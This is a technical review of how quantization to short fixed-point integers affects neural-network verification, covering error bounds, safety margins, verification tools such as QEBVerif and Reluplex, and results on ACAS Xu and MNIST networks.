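# Error Bounds, Safety Properties and the Choice of Bit-Widths in Quantized Neural Networks

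## Quantized networks and what can be proved about them

A neural network is a calculation that turns a list of numbers (pixel brightnesses, say, or the distance and speed of another aircraft) into a short list of scores through a series of layers. Each layer is made up of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. In most of the networks discussed here, that function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The numbers that pass from one layer to the next are called activations.

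Training usually produces weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, a format that spans magnitudes from about 10⁻³⁸ to 10³⁸. Networks rarely need that range at inference. Quantization replaces these numbers with integers of fewer bits, commonly 8 and sometimes 4, to save energy and memory. *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* (Abushahla, Varam et al., 2025) reports that a multiply-and-add on 8-bit integers uses roughly a twentieth of the energy of the floating-point version and a quarter of the memory.

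Quantizing a network produces a second network, the quantized network, which computes almost the same function as the original, the reference network. Anyone who wants to use the quantized network in an aircraft or a medical device would like a proof about it. They could try to prove that it stays close to the reference network or, as a separate claim, that its outputs are acceptable.

### From real numbers to short integers

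The fixed-point format has two parameters. Q is the total number of bits, and F is the number of those bits that stand for the fractional part. To convert a real number x, multiply it by 2^F, round to the nearest integer, and if that integer falls outside the available range, move it to the nearer end of the range:

x̂ = clamp(round(2^F · x), lo, hi)

A signed format runs from lo = −2^(Q−1) to hi = 2^(Q−1) − 1, and an unsigned one from 0 to 2^Q − 1. Dividing x̂ by 2^F gives the real number that the integer represents. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) bases its verification tool on this scheme. Other schemes divide by a scale factor that need not be a power of two, and some add an offset (the zero-point), but the rounding and clamping stay the same.

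Rounding changes a number by at most half a step, or 2^−(F+1), but the error from clamping has no such limit. With Q = 4 and F = 2, a signed number can only lie between −2 and 1.75, so a weight of 2.3 is scaled and rounded to 9, then clamped to 7, which represents 1.75. Using one fewer fractional bit would widen the range and bring the weight to 2.5, but it would also make the steps coarser for every other weight in that format.

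A single neuron shows how these errors combine. Let it have weights 0.85 and −0.4 and bias 0.1, and feed it the inputs 0.8 and 0.3. The exact output is 0.68 − 0.12 + 0.1 = 0.66. Here is the same neuron in integers, with signed weights and unsigned activations:

| | Exact | 8 bits (F = 6) | 4 bits (F = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.85 | 54 | 3 |
| Second weight | −0.4 | −26 | −2 |
| Bias | 0.1 | 6 | 0 |
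| First input | 0.8 | 51 | 3 |
| Second input | 0.3 | 19 | 1 |
| Sum before rescaling | 0.66 | 2,644 | 7 |
| Sum after rescaling and rounding | | 41 | 2 |
| Output as a real number | 0.66 | 0.641 | 0.5 |

Each product carries the factor 2^F twice, once from the weight and once from the input, so the hardware multiplies the bias by 2^F before adding it and divides the total by 2^F before the last rounding. At 4 bits the division gives 7/4 = 1.75, which rounds to 2. The error is about 0.02 at 8 bits and 0.16 at 4 bits. The 4-bit error would have been larger, but the final rounding happens to raise the output, which offsets some of the loss from the bias rounding to zero.

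This neuron is fully quantized because all its numbers are integers. Weight-only quantization shortens the weights and leaves the activations in floating point. With 4-bit weights and exact activations, the neuron gives 0.45, which is worse than the fully quantized 0.5 only because of that lucky rounding. Over a whole set of inputs, weight-only quantization can easily be the more accurate of the two. In a toy 4-bit network with two inputs, Zhang and colleagues found a largest error of 0.067 under full quantization and 0.044 with only the weights quantized. A bound proved for the weight-only version therefore does not cover the network that runs on integer hardware.

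An assignment of bit-widths can be uniform, with the same width throughout the network, or mixed, with widths that differ between layers because some tolerate coarse numbers better than others. In *MiCoPro*, Jiang and Lyu (2026) write a layer's setting as WxAy, so W4A8 means 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Our neuron gives 0.453 under W4A8. At this one input, adding bits to the activations makes the answer worse. The search in *MiCoPro* allows 25 bit-width pairs per layer when it quantizes an already trained network, so ten layers have about 10¹⁴ possible assignments, far too many to try one by one.

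The choice of scale is separate from the choice of bit-width. A per-layer scale gives all the weights of a layer the same step size, while per-channel scales give each output neuron (or each filter, in an image network) its own. Suppose one neuron's weights reach 2 in magnitude and its neighbour's never exceed 0.1. A shared signed 4-bit scale that covers the first neuron has steps of about 0.29, so every weight of the second rounds to zero. Giving the second neuron its own scale reduces its steps to about 0.014 with the same number of bits. Zhang and colleagues' definition is stricter than both, since it gives all the weights in the network one format.

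### Two statements to prove

Write N for the reference network, N̂ for the quantized one and X for a set of inputs. The first statement is an error bound:

for every x in X, |N̂(x) − N(x)| ≤ ε

where the bars stand for the largest difference in any output. Zhang and colleagues take X to be all the integer inputs within a radius r of a given one, and they require the difference to be strictly less than ε. Their definition has two details that are easy to miss. The networks do not receive exactly the same number: an unsigned 4-bit input of 9 enters the reference network as 9/15 = 0.6, while the quantized network treats it as 9/16, about 0.56, so a small discrepancy exists before the first layer has done anything. And for classifiers they check only the score of the class that the reference network predicts. The proved bound then covers that one score and none of its rivals.

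The second statement is a safety property:

for every x in X, N̂(x) lies in Y

where Y is the set of allowed outputs. The reference network has dropped out entirely. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, state the matter as a search: given one set of linear constraints on the inputs and another on the outputs, does some input satisfying the first produce an output satisfying the second? If the second set describes the forbidden outputs, the answer "no" is a proof of safety, and "yes" comes with an input that breaks the property.

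Local robustness fits this form. X contains all inputs within a distance r of some image, and Y contains the outputs in which the correct class scores higher than every other class. Checking this for a classifier with ten classes takes nine searches, one for each incorrect class that might score at least as high as the correct one.

A safety property can also limit a controller's output. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked a collision-avoidance network for cases in which the other aircraft is at least 55,948 feet (about 17 kilometres) away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while one's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. In these cases, the score for "clear of conflict", the advice to carry straight on, must not exceed 1,500. Lower scores are better in this system, so the property requires the network not to rate that advice too poorly when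 the intruder is distant and slow.

Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) call the two kinds of verification fundamentally different in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, because robustness concerns changes to the input and the error bound concerns changes to the network. Whether an error bound can still be turned into a robustness proof depends on the margin, which is the smallest lead the correct class has over any other class on X.

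### The tools

A verification method is sound if every claim it reports as proved is true. It is complete if it proves every true claim and refutes every false one, given enough time.

Abstract interpretation encloses a set of inputs in a simple shape and passes the whole set through the network at once. The simplest shape is a box, which gives every neuron a lower and an upper limit, and the method is then called interval arithmetic. If each integer input to the 4-bit neuron above can change by at most one in either direction, the first ranges from 2 to 4 and the second from 0 to 2. The smallest possible sum is 3·2 − 2·2 = 2 and the largest is 3·4 − 2·0 = 12, so dividing by 4 gives the interval from 0.5 to 3. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023) allows for a rounding error of 0.5 in either direction, which widens the interval to 0 to 3.5. Since the output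 is an integer, it must lie between 0 and 3. In real units, the neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.75 for all nine input pairs.

Boxes do not capture how neurons depend on one another. If two neurons both equal the same input, which ranges from 0 to 1, their difference is always 0, yet interval arithmetic puts it anywhere between −1 and 1. This overestimation builds up over many layers. Debbas and colleagues reduce it by using zonotopes, shapes in which every neuron is a linear expression in shared unknowns, so that equal terms cancel. Other methods keep a linear lower and upper bound for each neuron. All these methods are sound as long as the shape computed at each step contains every value the neurons can take. They are not complete, because the final shape may extend outside the allowed set only at points that no actual input reaches. When the shape extends outside the set, the result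 is therefore "unknown".

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) describes the network exactly instead. Weighted sums are linear already. A ReLU, y = max(0, x), needs one extra variable b that can only be 0 or 1, and a constant M larger than any value that occurs:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ x + M(1 − b), y ≤ M·b

With b = 1 these force y = x, and with b = 0 they force y = 0. Rounding needs an integer variable that lies within half a unit of the sum. To prove an error bound, Zhang and colleagues put both networks into one such program and check whether any input makes their outputs differ by at least ε. If the program has no solution, the bound holds, and any solution is a counterexample. The method is therefore sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but the solver may have to try very many combinations of the 0–1 variables. In 2017, Katz and colleagues tested Gurobi, a commercial solver, on eight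 simple queries about collision-avoidance networks. It solved three in about a second each and reached the four-hour limit on the other five.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a logical formula about numbers or bit strings can be true. The formula describes the network, the input set and the negation of the property, so the property is proved if the formula is unsatisfiable. A ReLU is most simply written as an if-then-else, but n of them can split the problem into 2^n cases. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, repairs the inconsistencies step by step, and splits into cases only after repairing the same ReLU five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. Reluplex works with real numbers, whereas *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural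 Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) uses formulas over bit strings, which reproduce the quantized network's integer arithmetic exactly.

Both kinds of SMT method are sound and complete in theory, but only for the network they model. A property proved for the real-valued network can fail for its quantized version, and Henzinger and colleagues note that ignoring rounding has already led to wrong conclusions about whether quantized networks are correct. Solvers also make rounding errors. Reluplex runs in floating point for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against accumulated error do not guarantee soundness.

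Using integers does not make the search easier in principle either. Alsmann and colleagues show that, for linear constraints, the problem is NP-complete for quantized networks of fixed precision, as it is for networks with exact arithmetic. Every known complete method can therefore take exponential time in the worst case.

### ACAS Xu and MNIST

Two test problems recur in this work. One is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together the networks take less than 3 megabytes. Each takes five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds) and gives a score to each of five options: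 clear of conflict, weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn and strong right turn. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) gives its size as about 13,000 parameters.

These networks are small, but they were hard to verify at first. Reluplex took about 110 hours to check the "clear of conflict" limit described above on 41 of the 45 networks, and it ran out of time on the other four. By 2023, the yearly competition for verification tools allowed 116 seconds for each of its 186 ACAS Xu tasks, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). Those tasks use the real-valued networks, so the speed-up may not carry over to quantized ones.

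MNIST is a collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, that a network must sort into ten classes. MNIST has no standard network, and the five that Zhang and colleagues trained range from one hidden layer of 100 neurons, with about 80,000 parameters, to four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each, with just under 4 million. At 4 bits, the worst affected of the five lost 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, and the largest lost about a quarter of a point. The largest has 4,890 neurons, counting inputs and outputs, compared with 310 in an ACAS Xu network. Abushahla and colleagues note that modern architectures can have billions of parameters.

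## Why a small output error can still break a safety property

An error bound can show that the quantized outputs are safe only if we also know how far inside the allowed set the reference outputs lie. A small error can push an output outside the set if the reference output is near the edge, but not if it is deep inside.

### How much slack an error uses up

Many safety properties are linear requirements of the form c·y ≥ d, where y is the list of output scores, c is a list of fixed coefficients and d is a number. Suppose someone has proved that each quantized score ŷᵢ differs from the reference score yᵢ by at most ε. Then

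c·ŷ = c·y + Σ cᵢ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ) ≥ c·y − ε·Σ|cᵢ|

In the worst case every score is off by the full ε in the harmful direction, which is down where the coefficient is positive and up where it is negative. The quantized network therefore meets the requirement on the whole input set X if the reference network meets a stricter one there:

c·y ≥ d + ε·Σ|cᵢ|

The ACAS Xu limit on the "clear of conflict" score has a single coefficient of size 1, so if the reference network keeps that score at or below 1,500 − ε, the quantized network keeps it at or below 1,500.

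For a correct classification, the score of the correct class i must exceed the score of any other class j. The coefficients are therefore +1 and −1, and their absolute values add up to 2, so the reference network's margin must be greater than 2ε. If the margin were exactly 2ε, the two quantized scores could tie.

Suppose the reference network scores an input 1.00 for the correct class and 0.95 for the next-highest class. With ε = 0.03, the condition requires a lead of more than 0.06, but the lead is only 0.05. Quantization may lower the first score to 0.97 and raise the second to 0.98. Both changes are within the error bound, but the network now picks the wrong class. With ε = 0.02, the scores would be 0.98 and 0.97 in the worst case, and the network would still pick the correct class.

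The factor of 2 assumes that the two errors push in opposite directions. Often they don't, because both scores are computed from the same last hidden layer and share its errors. If quantization lowers both scores by 0.03, the lead is still 0.05. A verifier can take advantage of this by bounding the change in the lead itself:

|(ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ) − (yᵢ − yⱼ)| ≤ δ

A lead above δ is then enough, and the smallest valid δ is never larger than 2ε.

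Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses a bound of this kind for networks that run in floating point. Suppose the activations of the last hidden layer carry an error vector of length at most D, and let Wᵢ and Wⱼ be the weight vectors that turn those activations into the two scores. The inherited error can change the lead by at most D times the length of Wᵢ − Wⱼ. For example, with weights (1, 1) and (1, 0.8) and D = 0.1, the difference of the weights is (0, 0.2), so the lead can change by at most 0.02. Bounding each score separately would give possible changes of 0.141 and 0.128, and so require a lead above 0.269. The hardware also rounds the two scores separately in the last layer, and Murray's bound adds these rounding errors together because they need not cancel.

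### Where the inference fails

An error bound alone does not show whether the reference network has any margin. If ε = 0, the quantized network reproduces every output of the reference network, including any unsafe ones. High test accuracy does not show that there is a margin either, because it counts correct answers only on the test images, while the margin is a minimum over every input in X.

Finding that minimum exactly is a verification problem of its own, but a cheap lower limit is sometimes available. If the lead changes by at most L for each unit of distance that the input moves (L is called a Lipschitz constant), then everywhere within distance r of an input x it is at least the lead at x minus L·r. Murray's certificate also subtracts the rounding errors:

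measured lead at x − L·r − E_centre − E_ball > 0

E_centre bounds the rounding error in the lead at x, and E_ball bounds it at any input within distance r. The constant L holds only for exact arithmetic, because rounding can make a floating-point output jump however little the input moves. The measured lead at x minus E_centre is therefore used as a lower bound on the exact lead there. Subtracting Lr gives a lower bound on the exact lead at the other input, and subtracting E_ball gives a lower bound on the floating-point lead at that input. If the measured lead is 1.0, L is 2 and r is 0.3, then Lr is 0.6, so E_centre and E_ball must add up to less than 0.4 to guarantee that the lead stays positive.

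Sometimes a margin exists, but the error bound covers too few scores. Zhang and colleagues, for example, prove a bound for the predicted class's score alone. In the example above, that score might fall only from 1.00 to 0.98 while the rival's rises from 0.95 to 1.20, which changes the predicted class.

The bound and the property may also cover different inputs. Murray uses the Euclidean distance between two images, whereas Zhang and colleagues limit the change in each input separately. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so changing every pixel by t produces a Euclidean distance of 28t. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a Euclidean radius of 0.3 allows all the pixels to change together by about 0.011 each, which is less than three of the 255 steps between black and white. If the robustness property lets every pixel change by three steps, an error bound over that Euclidean ball does not cover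 all of the property's inputs.

A deployed network can behave differently from the one that was verified. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behaviour depends on the order and precision of floating-point operations on the machine that runs them. These networks could make every verifier they tested give wrong results. Integer sums are the same in any order as long as nothing overflows, so a fully quantized network should be less vulnerable to this attack. Weight-only quantization does not provide that protection.

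Another problem arises when X contains inputs of more than one class. The scores of a real-valued ReLU network change continuously, so the top two must tie somewhere on any path from an image it classifies as a 4 to one it classifies as a 9. If the whole path lies in X, the margin on X is zero and no positive ε meets the condition. An error bound therefore cannot prove that two networks choose the same class everywhere in such a region, even if they do.

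Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, encountered this limit when they compared networks with pruned versions, which have some of the weights removed. Their tool, VeryDiff, tracks the difference between two networks layer by layer. In proving error bounds, it achieved a median speed-up of more than 10 times in eight of nine comparisons with other tools. But tracking the difference did not help to prove that both networks choose the same class, and the researchers argue that this holds for any method of this kind.

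Their remedy is to require agreement only where the classification is confident. Classifiers commonly turn scores into confidences with the softmax function, which gives class i the share e^(yᵢ) / Σ e^(yⱼ). If the reference network's top class has a confidence of at least p, no rival can have more than 1 − p. The ratio of the two confidences is e^(yᵢ − yⱼ), so

yᵢ − yⱼ ≥ ln(p / (1 − p))

A confidence of 0.9 guarantees that the top logit leads every other logit by at least about 2.2, so an error bound just under 1.1 on each logit preserves the predicted class. The confidence threshold therefore sets a minimum lead. Inputs below the threshold have no such guarantee, and the second network repeats the first network's confident mistakes.

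### Errors in a feedback loop

So far we have considered a single output from the network. When it is used as a controller, each output affects the network's next input. A slightly wrong command leaves the machine in a slightly different state, and the network computes the next command from that state.

Let xₖ be the state of the machine at step k. Under the reference controller the next state is f(xₖ, N(xₖ)), where f describes how the machine responds to a command. The quantized controller starts from the same state and follows its own path x̂ₖ. Write eₖ for the distance between the two paths, and make two assumptions:

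- under the reference controller, two states a distance e apart are at most L·e apart one step later;
- a change of ε in the command moves the next state by at most B·ε.

At the state x̂ₖ, replace the quantized controller's command with the one that the reference controller would give. This moves the next state by at most B·ε. Both paths now take a step under the same controller from states eₖ apart, so they end up at most L·eₖ apart. Adding the two distances gives

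eₖ₊₁ ≤ L·eₖ + B·ε

Since e₀ = 0, repeating the step k times gives

eₖ ≤ B·ε·(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

When L is below 1, the loop damps old errors, and the total error never exceeds B·ε/(1 − L). When L equals 1, the bound grows by B·ε at every step, and above 1 it grows exponentially.

Suppose the command error can shift the machine by half a centimetre per step. With L = 0.9, the two paths never separate by more than 5 centimetres. With L = 1, the bound reaches 25 centimetres after 50 steps, and with L = 1.1 it reaches almost 6 metres. Even with L = 0.9, a robot that the reference controller keeps 4 centimetres from a wall is not guaranteed to miss it.

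The derivation uses the error bound at x̂ₖ, a state on the quantized controller's path. If the set X contains only the states that the reference controller visits, the derivation fails once the quantized controller's path leaves X. The error bound must therefore hold on a set that also includes the states the quantized controller reaches as it drifts from the reference path.

Errors build up across the layers of a network in the same way. At each layer, Murray's bound multiplies the incoming error by roughly the largest factor by which that layer's weights can lengthen a vector, then adds the layer's own rounding error. For the networks Murray tested, the accumulated bound stays small in 32-bit floating point but becomes too large for certification to be feasible in 16-bit.

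### Large errors that do no harm

The margin condition is sufficient but not necessary for the network to choose the same class. If quantization halved every score, the network would still choose the same class for every input. But scores of 10 and 4 would become 5 and 2, an error of 5, when the condition requires an error of less than 3. An input at which the error exceeds ε therefore shows that the error bound is false, but not whether the safety property holds.

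One number is enough to see this. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, point out that 5/16, or 0.3125, rounds to different sides of its true value as the number of fractional bits changes. Add a requirement that the stored value be at least 0.3:

| Fractional bits | Stored value | Error | At least 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | Yes |
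| 2 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | No |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.0625 | Yes |

The exact value has a slack of only 0.0125, so the margin condition fails in all three rows. The requirement still holds in two of them, including the one with by far the largest error. Safety is not monotonic in the number of bits, since going from one fractional bit to two breaks the property and adding a third restores it.

One way to avoid the problem is to leave the reference network out of the proof. In *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) compute lower and upper bounds on the integer network's own scores. If the lower bound for the correct class is above the upper bound for every other class, the network is robust, however far it is from the reference network.

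### Robustness from 6 to 10 bits

Giacobbe and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier in floating point to find out how often such reversals happen in a trained network. The classifier had 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and ten outputs. They made five quantized versions with 6 to 10 total bits and 2 to 6 fractional bits, and kept the input pixels at 8 bits in all of them. The quantized networks use integer arithmetic and drop the remainder after each weighted sum, so they round towards zero rather than to the nearest integer.

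They tested robustness on 300 images, allowing each pixel to change by one brightness step in the first 200 images and by two in the rest. For the quantized versions, they wrote the integer arithmetic as a formula over bit strings and used Boolector, an SMT solver, to search for a misclassified image within the allowed distance. For the real-valued network, they used Reluplex. Both methods are complete, apart from numerical errors in Reluplex.

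The median search time rose from 18 minutes at 6 bits to almost 9 hours at 10 bits, roughly doubling with each added bit. To get these times, Giacobbe and colleagues had to group each long sum in the formula as a balanced tree, because with the usual left-to-right order only the 6-bit searches finished within the 16-hour limit. At least one method timed out on 56 images, which left 244 for comparison, and those may be the easier ones.

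| Network | Correct (%) | Correct and robust (%) | Robust only in the real-valued network (%) | Robust only in the quantized network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 73.4 | 69.7 | 25.0 | 3.3 |
| 7 bits | 91.8 | 86.5 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| 8 bits | 92.2 | 88.9 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 9 bits | 94.3 | 91.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 bits | 95.5 | 91.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Real-valued | 94.7 | 91.4 | | |

At 6 bits, the quantized network is open to attack on a quarter of the images even though the real-valued network is robust on them, so a robustness proof for the real-valued network would not have held for the quantized one. This share falls quickly as the bit-width increases, reaching 0.4%, or a single image, at 9 and 10 bits. At every width, there are also some images for which the real-valued network is open to attack and the quantized one is not.

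The 25% needs careful interpretation because the study appears to count an image as not robust if the network misclassifies it before anyone has changed a pixel. At 6 bits, the network misclassifies 26.6% of the unmodified images. Only 3.7% were classified correctly but still open to attack, slightly more than the 3.3% for the real-valued network. Most of the robustness failures at 6 bits are therefore ordinary classification errors, which an accuracy test on unmodified images would have revealed. The few failures at 8 bits and above are harder to notice because accuracy there is close to that of the original network.

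Overall robustness never falls in this table as bits are added, but the robustness of individual images can be non-monotonic. Some images were robust at 7 bits and open to attack at 9 and 10. A proof for one bit-width therefore does not prove robustness at another, wider or narrower. Of the attacks found on the real-valued network, 6% failed on the 7-bit version and 20% on the 10-bit version.

In a second experiment, Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network on the records of 1,000 students to predict mathematics scores between 0 and 100. They computed the largest possible difference between the predictions for two students who differ only in gender. It was 15 points at 9 and 10 bits, 16 at 8, 17 at 7 and 22 at 6. The average prediction error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points throughout, and was highest at 10 bits, where the gender difference was smallest. A designer who chose the bit-width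 by average error would not have noticed the larger difference at 6 bits.

### Attacks, noise and number formats

Most other measurements of robustness at different bit-widths rely on attacks, which can show that a network is vulnerable but cannot prove that it is robust. Giacobbe and colleagues compared their exact results with those of a common attack that repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. The attack found every vulnerable image at 10 bits but missed more than a tenth of them at 7 bits. Studies that rely on attacks may therefore overestimate the robustness of networks with low bit-widths.

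Subject to that caution, the results on bit-width disagree. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) tested networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Under SPSA, an attack that uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients, accuracy was 64% at 1 bit, 26% at 2, 43% at 3 and 25% at 4, compared with 41% in floating point. Overall accuracy, and not just the result for single images, therefore changed irregularly with bit-width. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) found a steadier trend on MNIST, where networks with fewer weight bits tended to be more resistant and 1-bit weights did best. This is the opposite of the trend in Giacobbe and colleagues' table, but it comes from a one-step gradient attack on a network with a single hidden layer, so weak attacks may explain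 part of it.

More recent work studies random noise in the computation, which matters for analog hardware and is a milder test than a change chosen by an attacker. In *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025), reducing two larger image networks from 8 bits to 4 raised the noise level one could tolerate from 0.024 to 0.031 but lowered the other's from 0.452 to 0.281. Using 16 bits instead of 8 brought no improvement. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports that training with noise has a much larger effect, raising tolerance from 0.15–0.49 to 2.6–3.0. Robustness to noise seems to depend less on bit-width than on how the network was trained.

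Murray's measurements from 2026 come closest to testing the margin condition, although they concern floating-point formats rather than short integers. Murray took a formally verified certifier that assumes exact arithmetic and looked for inputs that it wrongly declared robust. In 32-bit floating point, Murray found them for all three image networks tested, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. In 16-bit floating point, the radii were between about 0.0004 and 0.009. At the radii normally used for these networks, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search around the certified test images found no false certificate in 32-bit arithmetic, because the rounding errors were much smaller than the margins. Integers of 4 or 8 bits are coarser than 16-bit floating point, so they would probably produce false certificates at larger radii, but Murray did not test them.

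Murray then deliberately added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. This change makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but in floating point it increases the rounding errors by a factor of about a million. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images as robust. For at least 24 of them, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued. The margins in exact arithmetic were nearly the same before and after the change, so a margin proof without an error bound could not have distinguished the two networks.

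## QEBVerif and zonotopes: bounding the gap between the two networks

The margin condition is useful only if someone can prove an error bound for the deployed network. Zhang and colleagues built QEBVerif to prove such bounds for fully quantized ReLU networks. It first computes an interval that contains the error, which takes seconds or minutes. If the interval is too wide to prove the requested bound, it runs an exact search, which can take hours.

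### Subtracting two output ranges

Zhang and colleagues explain the method on a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(−0.7x₁ + 0.8x₂)

y = 0.3h₁ + 0.7h₂

With 4 bits, two of them fractional, the weights become 1.25 and −0.25 for h₁, −0.75 and 0.75 for h₂, and 0.25 and 0.75 for y. The integer inputs 9 and 6 correspond to 0.6 and 0.4 in the reference network, which outputs 0.192. In the quantized network, the first hidden neuron receives (5·9 − 6)/16 = 2.44, which rounds to 2. The second receives a negative sum and outputs 0, so the network's output is 2/16 = 0.125. The error is 0.067, and no other input within one step of (9, 6) gives a larger error.

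If only the inputs and weights are quantized and the hidden neurons keep their exact values, the largest error is 0.044. It occurs at a different input, (10, 5), where the fully quantized network has an error of 0.033 because rounding happens to increase its first hidden value.

If each input can change by up to three steps, there are 49 combinations, and checking them all shows that the error ranges from −0.152 to 0.002. A network with hundreds of inputs has far too many combinations to check one by one, so a verifier has to bound the error without listing them.

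Enclosing each network's output separately and subtracting the ranges is the obvious way to bound the error, but it can overestimate the error because it ignores that both networks receive the same input. The reference output lies between 0.108 and 0.327, and interval arithmetic puts the quantized output between 0.0625 and 0.4375, which gives an error between −0.265 and 0.330. The upper end pairs the largest quantized output with the smallest reference output, even though no single input produces both. The same method would give an error of up to 0.219 between the reference network and an exact copy of itself.

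### Carrying the difference through the layers

The first stage of QEBVerif, differential reachability analysis, encloses the difference between the two networks at every neuron instead of only at the end. Paulsen and colleagues had introduced the idea in 2020 with ReluDiff, a tool for comparing two real-valued networks. Write W and x for a neuron's weights and inputs in the reference network, and W̃ and x̃ for the real numbers that their quantized versions represent. Then

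W̃x̃ − Wx = W̃(x̃ − x) + (W̃ − W)x

The term W̃(x̃ − x) is the error carried over from the previous layer, and (W̃ − W)x is the new error from rounding this layer's weights. The analysis adds any change in the bias and up to half a quantization step in either direction for rounding the result.

For the first hidden neuron in the example, the inherited error lies between −0.059 and −0.022. It arises entirely because the two networks scale their inputs slightly differently (1/16 and 1/15). The change in the weights adds between −0.01 and 0.03. Rounding this neuron adds at most half a step, or 0.125, in either direction, so the total error lies between −0.194 and 0.133. This rounding accounts for about three quarters of the interval's width.

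The two networks then apply different activation functions. The reference neuron uses ReLU, which has no upper limit. The quantized neuron uses ReLU capped at t, the largest number its format can hold, which is 3.75 in this example. Over the input set, the sum entering the reference neuron can be always positive, always negative, or sometimes each, which gives three patterns. The sum entering the quantized neuron can stay below 0, stay between 0 and t, stay above t, cross only 0, cross only t, or cross both, which gives six. Together they have 3 × 6 = 18 combinations, compared with nine if both neurons used ordinary ReLU.

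The combinations change the error in different ways. If the activation leaves both sums unchanged, their difference is unchanged too. If the reference neuron always outputs 0, the difference is the quantized neuron's output. If the reference neuron is always active and the quantized one is always at its upper limit t, the difference is t minus the reference value, however large that value is. In the example, the difference at the second hidden neuron is between −0.204 and 0.123 before the activation. After the activation, the reference value never exceeds 0.2 and the quantized value never falls below 0, so the analysis can raise the lower limit to −0.2.

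At the output, the interval runs from −0.245 to 0.118. The analysis can therefore prove any error bound above 0.245, whereas subtracting the ranges could only prove bounds above 0.330. The true maximum error is 0.152.

QEBVerif also has a symbolic version of this stage. It bounds each neuron above and below by linear expressions in the network's inputs, and subtracts these expressions before substituting numbers, so that equal terms cancel. The first hidden neuron's interval shrinks to between −0.168 and 0.107. At the output, the same formulas give an interval from −0.197 to 0.205. This is wider than the earlier interval but closer to centred on zero, so the proven error bound falls from 0.245 to 0.205.

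### The exact search

Suppose the requested bound is 0.18. This bound holds, but neither version of the first stage can prove it. QEBVerif then uses the mixed-integer program that describes both networks to search for an input whose error is at least 0.18.

The error d can be positive or negative, and a linear program has no absolute-value operation. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a variable η equal to max(d, 0), which they encode with one extra 0–1 variable, as they do for a ReLU. Then |d| = 2η − d, because the right-hand side is 2d − d = d when d is positive and 0 − d = −d when d is negative. The program has no solution for a bound of 0.18, but it has one for a bound of 0.15, the input (6, 8).

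The first stage also speeds up the search. If a neuron is always on or always off over the input set, the program needs no 0–1 variable for it. The program can also use the hidden neurons' difference intervals as extra constraints.

### What each stage proved

In the main ACAS Xu experiment, Zhang and colleagues used one of the 45 networks, five input points and five error bounds from 0.05 to 0.4, which makes 25 tasks for each radius. A radius of r lets every input change by up to r/256. They gave weights and activations the same number of bits and kept the inputs at 8 bits. The table shows how many of the 25 tasks they could prove with each method, either subtracting separate ranges or using the symbolic analysis.

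| Bits | Method | r = 3 | r = 6 | r = 13 | r = 19 | r = 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Subtraction | 15 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Symbolic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Subtraction | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Symbolic | 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | Subtraction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Symbolic | 24 | 18 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | Subtraction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Symbolic | 25 | 22 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

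Nobody knows how many of the unproved bounds are true, so the counts don't give a success rate. Average run times were at most 2.4 seconds.

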